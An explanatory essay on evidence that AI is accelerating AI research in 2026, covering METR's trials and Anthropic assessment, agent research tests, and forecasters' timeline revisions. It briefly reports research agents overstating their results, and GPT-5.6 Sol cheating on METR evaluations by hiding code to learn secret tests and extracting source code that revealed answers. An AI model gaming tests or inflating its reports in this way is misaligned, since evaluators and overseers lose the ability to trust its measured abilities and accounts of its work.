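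METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. By February, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these results unreliable because many more developers had refused to join a study that would sometimes make them work without AI.

Other developers took part but held back the tasks they expected AI to speed up. Suppose a developer's tasks all take the same time without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but doesn't affect the rest. AI then saves 25% of the developer's time, but METR will measure no saving if the developer keeps the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial.

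METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that many developers now run several agents at once, so the time each task takes no longer measures how much they get done. For example, a developer might have three agents working at the same time on jobs that would each take him two hours by hand. If all three finish after three hours, each job took 50% longer than it would have by hand, but he got six hours of work done in three.

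METR thinks recent tools speed developers up materially, but it can't say by how much. A randomised trial is the best way to measure this, but it stopped working once the tools were so good that people wouldn't give them up.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, looks at a whole company's progress. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, using about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try those models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

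The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

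The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included all developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. A slow period before late 2025 would also exaggerate the change. A rise of 21 points in the latest year would be 1.9 times an earlier rate of 11 points a year, but only 1.5 times a rate of 14.

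Scores from unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more plausible. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges that data from public models alone would also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise steady pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI.) He argues that the scores of Anthropic's later internal models rule out this single-jump explanation.

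Public time horizons show no sign that the whole industry's pace has doubled. If the doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found had halved to 1.8 months, horizons would have risen from roughly 12 hours in February to nearly 180 hours by September, far longer than GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week. But Astra is OpenAI's model, so Anthropic could still have sped up on its own.

Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. If it is 1.4 times, the figure for all developers, AI alone would have raised it to only about 1.3 times.

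METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, didn't cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the acceleration, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about how much credit AI deserved.

### The missing evidence

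Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could give only general descriptions of some of it, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers speed up. That reason is believable, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the 80% estimate at all. METR also says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

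There are a few other reasons for caution. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, but declined its offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also notes that criticising redactions could lead companies to refuse it access in future, though it criticised the redactions anyway.

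In August, Anthropic described the speedup in its research more modestly in public than in private, even though a company preparing to sell shares might want investors to believe that its research is speeding up. Publicly, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2 and that it considered a higher figure plausible, although it thought its estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

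The public evidence is therefore stronger for some acceleration at Anthropic than for a doubling. The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration depends heavily on trusting METR.

### Agents on their own

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test by Epoch AI of whether agents can do research. The agents tried to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which human researchers had recently published. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper on that method, and they ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

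GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Owen's full report (2026). Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it.

The published method was a hard standard to meet, because researchers choose which results to publish. Nobody knows how many human teams tried to improve the same kind of training and failed. A competent researcher with the same budget might well have fallen short of the published method too. Still, the gap between 15% and 100% is large.

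In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at complete projects. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but hadn't made public. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credits for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

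The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but they tested them on small datasets, some made up for the purpose, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.

They also managed the projects badly. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They spent less than half their model budget and finished hours early with papers they didn't consider good enough. When AI reviewers criticised the research, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

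Conference reviewers might have been more lenient, but their decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Kirgis and colleagues chose the original authors as reviewers because they had spent months on the same questions. These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach. That bias can't fully explain their verdicts, since the AI reviewers the agents consulted also never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds.

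Two papers are a very small sample. A different agent might also have done better, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures.

### Why a poor researcher can be a good assistant

METR's assessment covers Anthropic's progress, which comes from people working with agents, while these tests measured what agents do without people. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though staff described "signs of life".

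Kirgis and colleagues' agents were good at implementing experiments, which used to hold researchers back. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people had often skipped experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Researchers still supply the judgement the agents lacked, such as recognising that a dataset is too small or dropping an idea that isn't working.

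Some AI research also needs less judgement, because a program can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which agents beat skilled people at improving a fixed measure, such as how quickly a small language model can be trained. A company can run thousands of such attempts and keep the few that work, whereas finding the good papers among thousands would take much more effort.

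Anthropic also had access to newer and stronger models than those in the tests. The AECI consists largely of well-specified tasks, so its scores could rise twice as fast even if the models' skill at choosing research questions did not. The two bodies of evidence would conflict only if someone claimed that agents were already replacing Anthropic's researchers, and METR doesn't claim that.

### How much help would it take?

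Doubling a company's progress takes much more than doubling its researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), who had no part in METR's assessment, works through a simple model of this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find ways to use that power more efficiently. If each contributes half of the progress and only efficiency speeds up, it has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If efficiency contributes two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
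2. Finding these efficiencies takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work done. For discoveries to come 2 to 3 times as fast on the same chips, researchers would have to do 4 to 9 times as much.
3. The easy ideas go first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. Cotra's rough guess for October 2026 is a tenfold increase.

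She notes that this is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The match is weak confirmation, since METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Cotra's answer also depends heavily on her assumptions. If researchers' work counts for 70% and experiments for 30%, making discoveries come 2.5 times as fast takes less than four times as much work. With the weights reversed, it takes about 21 times as much. The size of the acceleration matters just as much. If progress has sped up by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, her first two steps, with equal weights, require only about three times as much work.

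The acceleration will compound only if agents' research speed grows faster than the amount of work each new generation of models requires. For example, a generation might take six months to build. If each generation makes research 30% faster but the next one requires 20% more work, the following two would take about 5.5 months and then 5.1. If the next one requires 40% more work, they would take about 6.5 months and then 7, even though agents would still be speeding up research.

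Cotra thinks a simple extrapolation of the compounding points to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. The extrapolation assumes that no bottleneck slows progress. Some forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's assessment.

### Chips, training time and judgement

Computing power is the most obvious bottleneck, and how much it limits research depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. In Cotra's model it always can, but with diminishing returns, so a hundred times as much work on the same chips yields only ten times as many discoveries. Real research may be less flexible, because some methods work on a small model but fail on a large one, and researchers can find out which only by training the large one. In that case, past a certain point, faster researchers would just spend more time waiting for chips.

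Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, identifies limited computing power and months-long training runs as the two major obstacles to runaway progress. It expects both to slow progress, but thinks companies may find ways around them. Better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so further AI research could reduce both obstacles.

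*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is important evidence from people who saw the internal data, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Outsiders may also notice a bottleneck late. METR (2026) points out that measures of capability lag behind the research, because a change shows up in these measures only once it is part of a finished model.

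Judgement could become the main limit on the speed of AI research if agents keep improving faster at engineering than at choosing what to do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* raises the problem that hard-to-automate tasks will take up a growing share of researchers' time. If agents did 80% of a researcher's work instantly and she did the rest at her old speed, she would be five times as productive, and better coding by the agents could not increase that further.

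Her remaining 20% might also grow. If she used to read the results of two experiments a week, she may now have ten to read, written up by agents that sometimes present a weak result as a strong one. Checking them all carefully takes much of the time the agents saved, but without those checks she may use a month of the company's computing power on an idea that never worked.

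## What was expected of agents, and how the forecasts fared

Forecasters mostly overestimated agents in 2025 and underestimated them in 2026. Several of the most careful ones pushed their predicted dates back in the second half of 2025, shortly before progress sped up, and then had to bring them forward again. By November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, some of them expected that AI companies would be able to do without human researchers sometime in 2027.

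### A year of agents, or a decade

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and make a real difference to what companies produce, as NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) reported. Because he said "may", the forecast is hard to prove wrong. Programmers did use agents that year, and by September Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year. But on the wider range of jobs in the Remote Labor Index, the best agent that October matched the human freelancer on only 2.5% of projects, so most companies outside software probably noticed little change.

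*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave a fuller description in April 2025. In its scenario, the personal assistants of mid-2025 can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but few people use them. Coding agents take instructions over Slack and sometimes save days of work. Both kinds are unreliable, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month.

That was a good forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) point out in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, and that such agents did struggle to find users. The scenario's main error here was expecting people to direct coding agents largely through office chat programs. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own team's work, but anyone who used these products in 2025 can check the description.

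Andrej Karpathy was harsher, saying in October 2025 that agents "just don't work" as employees and that fixing them would take about a decade. Willison reports that one reason was Karpathy's experience with Claude Code and Codex, which he had tried on his own project, nanochat, and found unhelpful on balance. They kept misreading his code because it was unlike most other code.

Karpathy's ten-year forecast has nine years left, but some of the obstacles he named have already changed. He said agents couldn't use computers properly, and a year later GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a difficult test of computer use. He also said you can't tell an agent something and expect it to remember. Agents now keep notes, but the model itself still learns nothing from the job, so he has been right about this so far.

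### The mood changes

Within four months of Karpathy's interview, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and many programmers had changed how they worked. Claude Code's annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) passed $2.5 billion in early February 2026. Agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, the kind of program that turns code into something a computer can run, with little human help. Willison (2026) later called 2026 the year that this way of making software "really took off" at OpenAI, as it had nearly everywhere else. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which already had a podcast episode about what had happened to forecasts in 2025, made another called *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do the full range of human mental work.)

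In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". Altman had set this target in October 2025, when he called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and judged its own result. The definition is also easy to meet, since it covers only well-defined tasks that a person directs. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) adds that the agents' long working hours show how much work OpenAI gives them but not how many researchers it could replace.

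A drop in researchers' requests for help from colleagues is better evidence for the claim. OpenAI reports that several teams held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, that attendance fell in 2026, and that one team ended its sessions altogether. Posts to a main internal help channel also fell. Researchers had no reason to stay away just to make the agents look good, so the agents were probably doing a job that people used to do. Whether that makes them interns depends on the definition. OpenAI's March 2028 goal would be much easier to judge if the company published its test for a "legitimate AI researcher" in advance.

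### Marking *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, 2027 was the authors' *modal*, or single most likely, year for the arrival of superhuman AI, though many readers took it as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive then. The authors' medians, the dates by which they thought the chance was 50%, were later because they also gave some probability to many years after 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by the co-author Scott Alexander, says that Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case, faster than about four fifths of the futures they considered possible. On that reading, the authors should have expected progress to be slower than in the scenario, as it was.

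| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025, for OpenAI |

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on measures like these was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% after more data came in.

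The single percentage depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. The result for METR's 80% time horizon also depends on which version of the forecast is used. The horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a central run of the team's forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace on the team's published graph, because the graph contained an error. Readers in 2025 could see only the graph, so 66% is the fairer figure.

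Lifland and Kokotajlo also used the percentage to move the scenario's dates. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. The calculation applies one rate to all measures of progress, but they moved at different rates. In February, the speedup that AI gave to AI research was well behind the scenario. In November, the same team concluded from METR's assessment that it was five months ahead.

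### Two forecasters who said they were wrong

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published by Redwood Research in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt said he had seen a reasonable case for very fast progress that year, with a time horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and guessed that time horizons would double every 170 days.

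At that pace, starting from GPT-5, the best model would have reached a working week in about July 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached it in September 2026, about ten months earlier. He was right that the fast scenario hadn't happened, but progress after that was faster than he expected.

By spring 2026 he had reversed course. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, slightly above his original estimate. (SWE is software engineering.) Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6 had exceeded his expectations. He had also given agents two software projects that he thought would take people three to thirty years of work. The agents completed what looked to him like three to twelve months of that work, though the code was poor.

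Greenblatt said his main mistake was underestimating agents' time horizons on large programming tasks that are easy to check. He had expected them to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they now looked about 20 times as long. An agent on such a task can write its own tests and keep fixing whatever fails, so a bad decision rarely ruins the job.

He may have made the opposite mistake about ordinary work. He thought time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's success rates from October imply that they were about 18 times shorter at 50% success, though the agents' ability may explain only part of that gap.

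On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She had extended the long-run trend, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and added a little in case the recent faster pace was real. Seven weeks later, she called this forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours.

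Opus 4.6 changed her mind. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, though only four reliably. With ten months left, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of the tasks that take people 24 hours in December.

She was right to revise her forecast, because the best models reached about 40 hours by September, already the top of her January range. Her revised forecast may turn out slightly high, since 40 hours in early September would grow to a little over 80 by the end of December if horizons double every 3.6 months. However, November's models were ahead of the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which could make up the difference. Her January forecast for the index was also too low. She expected a top score of 169 at the end of the year, but GPT-6 Astra reached that in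 September.

A year earlier, in December 2024, she had made the opposite error on benchmarks, overestimating 2025's progress on every one she was asked about except FrontierMath. But she underestimated revenue, predicting that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach about $17 billion, when the figure used to score her was $30.5 billion. It would therefore not have been safe to correct her forecasts by assuming either that benchmark progress outpaces forecasts or that customers lag behind benchmarks.

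Cotra's 100-hour guess may also be hard to score because she suspects that a time horizon starts to lose its meaning at several weeks, since people nearly always split projects of that length into parts. Many month-long software projects may be collections of shorter tasks. If so, an agent that could handle the parts and coordinate them would have no definite limit on the length of project it could complete.

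### Four forecasts in a year

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates more publicly than anyone else. For most of 2026 it forecast a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In November it concentrated on a harder one, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. These are the median dates of two of its members:

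| When they forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The first row itself resulted from a move in the other direction, toward later dates. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a model that put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous one. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Eleven months later, METR's assessment contradicted that assumption more directly than any other.

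In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier, giving four reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They switched to METR's new task suite, added results for newer models, and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

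The last change reflects his judgement of what the milestone requires rather than measured progress. At a steady doubling time of four months, it alone brings the milestone about six months closer. He made it because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, but that model was also among the new results and helped to shorten the doubling time. One release therefore affected the forecast in at least three ways, even though METR's estimate for it was extremely noisy. The revision has still held up well, since METR's later doubling time of 3.6 months is even shorter than the ones they chose.

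**August.** Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say their forecasts "haven't changed much", although Kokotajlo's median came forward by more than half a year and Lifland's by about six months. Most of the work went into finding methods that didn't depend on time horizons. Their favourite starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extend the amount above 1. With Kokotajlo's numbers, the simple version goes like this:

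1. The current uplift is 2, which is 1 above no help.
2. An Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, which is 19 above. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings.
3. Each doubling takes five months, so the milestone arrives after 21 months, in May 2028.

The answer depends heavily on current facts that nobody knows well. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which gives a date of November 2027. If the doubling time stays at five months and the uplift is 1.2, the higher of two estimates from METR's troubled trial with open-source developers, the date is May 2029. Kokotajlo's full model is more complicated and gives earlier dates than the simple one.

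He found it encouraging that methods using uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates. But one person chose the inputs for all three, and the team acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favoured the answers they already believed.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They said the biggest single source of the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, published five days earlier.

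This was a moderate shift for Kokotajlo, who in August had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland moved much further, since in August he had given even the easier milestone only a 10% chance of arriving before June 2027.

### An outcome with a 4% chance

Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, the forecast chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three.

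When a model gives an event a 4% chance and the event seems to happen, the model may be wrong, the observation may be wrong, or something unlikely may have happened. To account for this, one of the team's new methods keeps only the simulated futures in which the speedup reached 1.7 by November. In those futures, the median date for reaching a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Requiring the futures to match a smaller speedup in May as well makes the date later, because they then grow more slowly than those chosen on the November figure alone.

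Filtering treats the 1.7 as certain. If an assessment would report such a speedup in 80% of the cases where it was real and 10% of the cases where it wasn't, someone who initially gave the speedup a 4% chance of being real should raise that to 25% after seeing the report. These error rates are invented, and the team had good reason to trust METR's staff, who had seen internal data, over a model built partly on guesses. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3, which the model gave a much higher probability.

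The team didn't rely on filtering alone. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028:

- Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027.
- Extending a chart of how much of its research Anthropic had automated gave late 2027.
- Extending staff members' own reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028, the latest date.

Much of the evidence concerns one company, so an error in that evidence could move several of these dates together. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusion. They couldn't determine why the old model had been wrong.

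Other people changed their forecasts at the same time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a risk of AI taking over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also found that many people remained sceptical. Those who changed their forecasts were responding to the same heavily redacted report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

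Large revisions can be reasonable. A forecaster who had ignored Opus 4.6 because its measurement was noisy would have done worse than Cotra or Kokotajlo. Still, Greenblatt's probability went from 25% to 15% and back to almost 30% in little more than a year, and Kokotajlo's dates slipped to late 2029 before returning to 2027. Anyone planning around such a forecast should expect it to move by a year or more in either direction before the plan is finished.

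### Milestones that nobody can watch

The 2027 forecasts will be harder to score than Cotra's. An AI company will probably never have to choose between its engineers and its AI tools, so outsiders can't observe which it would choose. They can't infer it from employment figures either, since a company might keep its engineers long after the milestone because they are still useful, or lay off many of them before it to save money.

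The answer could also depend on how the question is worded. If all the engineers had to leave tonight, nobody left would know why the older systems worked as they did, and a manager might give up the AI tools instead. Given six months to prepare, the same manager might keep the AI tools and lose the engineers. So two forecasters could agree on every fact about a company and still disagree about whether it had an Automated Coder.

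Forecasters try to avoid this problem by tying a milestone to something measurable, such as a one-year time horizon or a twentyfold uplift, but the link is a guess. By August, Lifland and colleagues weren't sure that *any* finite time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder.

Anthropic instead defines one of its own thresholds by speed. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Although this definition refers to something already happening, people still disagree about whether Anthropic has met it. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, after reading METR's public report, thought it already had.

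Anthropic also made the next big prediction to come due, that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt puts the chance of this at about 6%, using his own definition of powerful AI because Anthropic's prediction wasn't precise enough to prove true or false.

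## From longer tasks to wider deployment

The forecasters who now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 are predicting what will happen inside a few AI companies. Many people draw a broader conclusion from the same trend. Agents can already do a week's work and the length of task they can do doubles every few months, so companies everywhere will soon hand over projects that take months. That conclusion needs several assumptions besides the trend. Written out, the argument has five premises:

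1. The best agents can finish well-specified software tasks that take a person about a working week.
2. Time horizons will keep growing at something like the recent pace for another one to two years.
3. The growth carries over to the work that organisations would want to delegate.
4. Delegating this work pays, even after counting the time spent checking it and the cost of mistakes.
5. Organisations and governments allow it.

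If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. The real premises aren't independent, since an agent that reported its failures would be easier both to check and to permit. Their truth can also vary with the kind of work, so the argument might hold for programming but not for accounting.

### How solid is the working week?

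The 40 hours used below is a round number for the "work week" that Faisal reports, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If METR's task times were systematically off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the true horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, an error of that size would move each date below by just over four months.

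Cheating adds to the uncertainty, because every cheat that METR misses makes a horizon look longer than it is. METR (2026) began measuring the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated attempts to cheat. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

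The choice of starting date, by contrast, makes the estimate too low. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and Claude Fable 5.2's lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index would correspond to a little more than one doubling, so the best agents in November may already exceed 40 hours. None of these corrections is large enough to reduce a week to an hour, and this is the best supported of the five premises.

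### Extending the line from 40 hours

Growth is exponential if every doubling takes the same time, and superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. The simple extrapolation assumes exponential growth from 40 hours in November 2026:

1. A working month is about 167 hours, or 4.2 times as long. That is 2.06 doublings.
2. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents reach it in 7 months, in June 2027. At seven months per doubling, the older pace, they need 14 months and get there in January 2028.
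3. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times as long. That is 5.64 doublings, which take 20 months at the faster pace (July 2028) and 40 at the slower one (March 2030).

At the faster pace, the horizon would reach about 4,900 hours, or two and a half working years, by the end of 2028, compared with about 475 hours, or 12 working weeks, at the slower pace. Both figures are extrapolations for tidy software tasks at a 50% success rate.

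Growth may also change pace along the way. This table adds two cases in which the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less or 10% more time than the last:

| Growth from 40 hours | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 7 months | 16 months |
| Every doubling 3.6 months | 7 months | 20 months |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 8 months | 26 months |
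| Every doubling 7 months | 14 months | 40 months |

The first three rows barely differ over the next eight months, so METR's measurements in mid-2027 probably won't show which is right. The top row implies an infinite horizon after three years if taken literally, so superexponential curves of this kind are useful for a few doublings at most.

### The case for a slowdown

Reinforcement learning may have given developers a few years of unusually cheap progress. Until 2024 they spent nearly all their computing power on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They could therefore increase reinforcement learning tenfold without much effect on the total bill. Suppose it starts at 1 unit of computing power out of 100:

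| Reinforcement learning | Pretraining | Total | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 100 | |
| 10 | 99 | 109 | 9% |
| 100 | 99 | 199 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 99 | 1,099 | 452% |

The first tenfold increase adds almost nothing to the cost of training, while the third makes training more than five times as expensive. If cheap increases like the first caused the fast growth in horizons since 2024, that growth should slow when they run out. It would then depend again on how fast companies can add computing power overall. Before 2024, horizons and computing power both grew roughly three- to fourfold a year, so horizons doubled every six to seven and a half months.

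The evidence for this argument is mixed so far. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research observed that companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning without producing a very large jump, which suggests the extra training was less powerful than its advocates had hoped. But horizons grew faster over the following months, although the argument implies that their growth should have slowed. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown either, though a trend line fitted to several years of models would barely change if a slowdown had begun this summer.

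Chips and money also limit the trend. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. A company that spends $10 billion a year on training and triples its budget every year would spend $90 billion a year after two years and $2.4 trillion after five. Investors might fund $90 billion, but nobody could fund $2.4 trillion. A lack of money is therefore more likely to end the trend around 2030 than before the end of 2028, unless investors lose patience early.

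Past data can't show when a slowdown will come, because an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then flattens, looks like an exponential in its early part. METR points out that if you fit such a curve to the horizons so far, small differences in the data produce very different ceilings.

### The case for a speed-up

If AI is speeding up AI research, as METR believes it is at Anthropic, doubling times could get shorter. The same chips limit that process, and so does agents' continuing lack of judgement.

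Newer evidence comes from pretraining. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, recently broke from its earlier trend in OpenAI's data, and on 24 November METR published an analysis of the acceleration. The argument for a slowdown is based on the assumption that reinforcement learning produced most of the recent progress. If pretraining has sped up as well, developers have a second source of progress when reinforcement learning becomes expensive.

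However, two indexes of model capabilities, Epoch's ECI and the MCI, show no matching break. On 5 December METR suggested a reason, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, meaning the text they write while working on a problem. Benchmark scores depend on this skill but perplexity doesn't, so a model could get much better at predicting text before its scores showed it. The hypothesis appears in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

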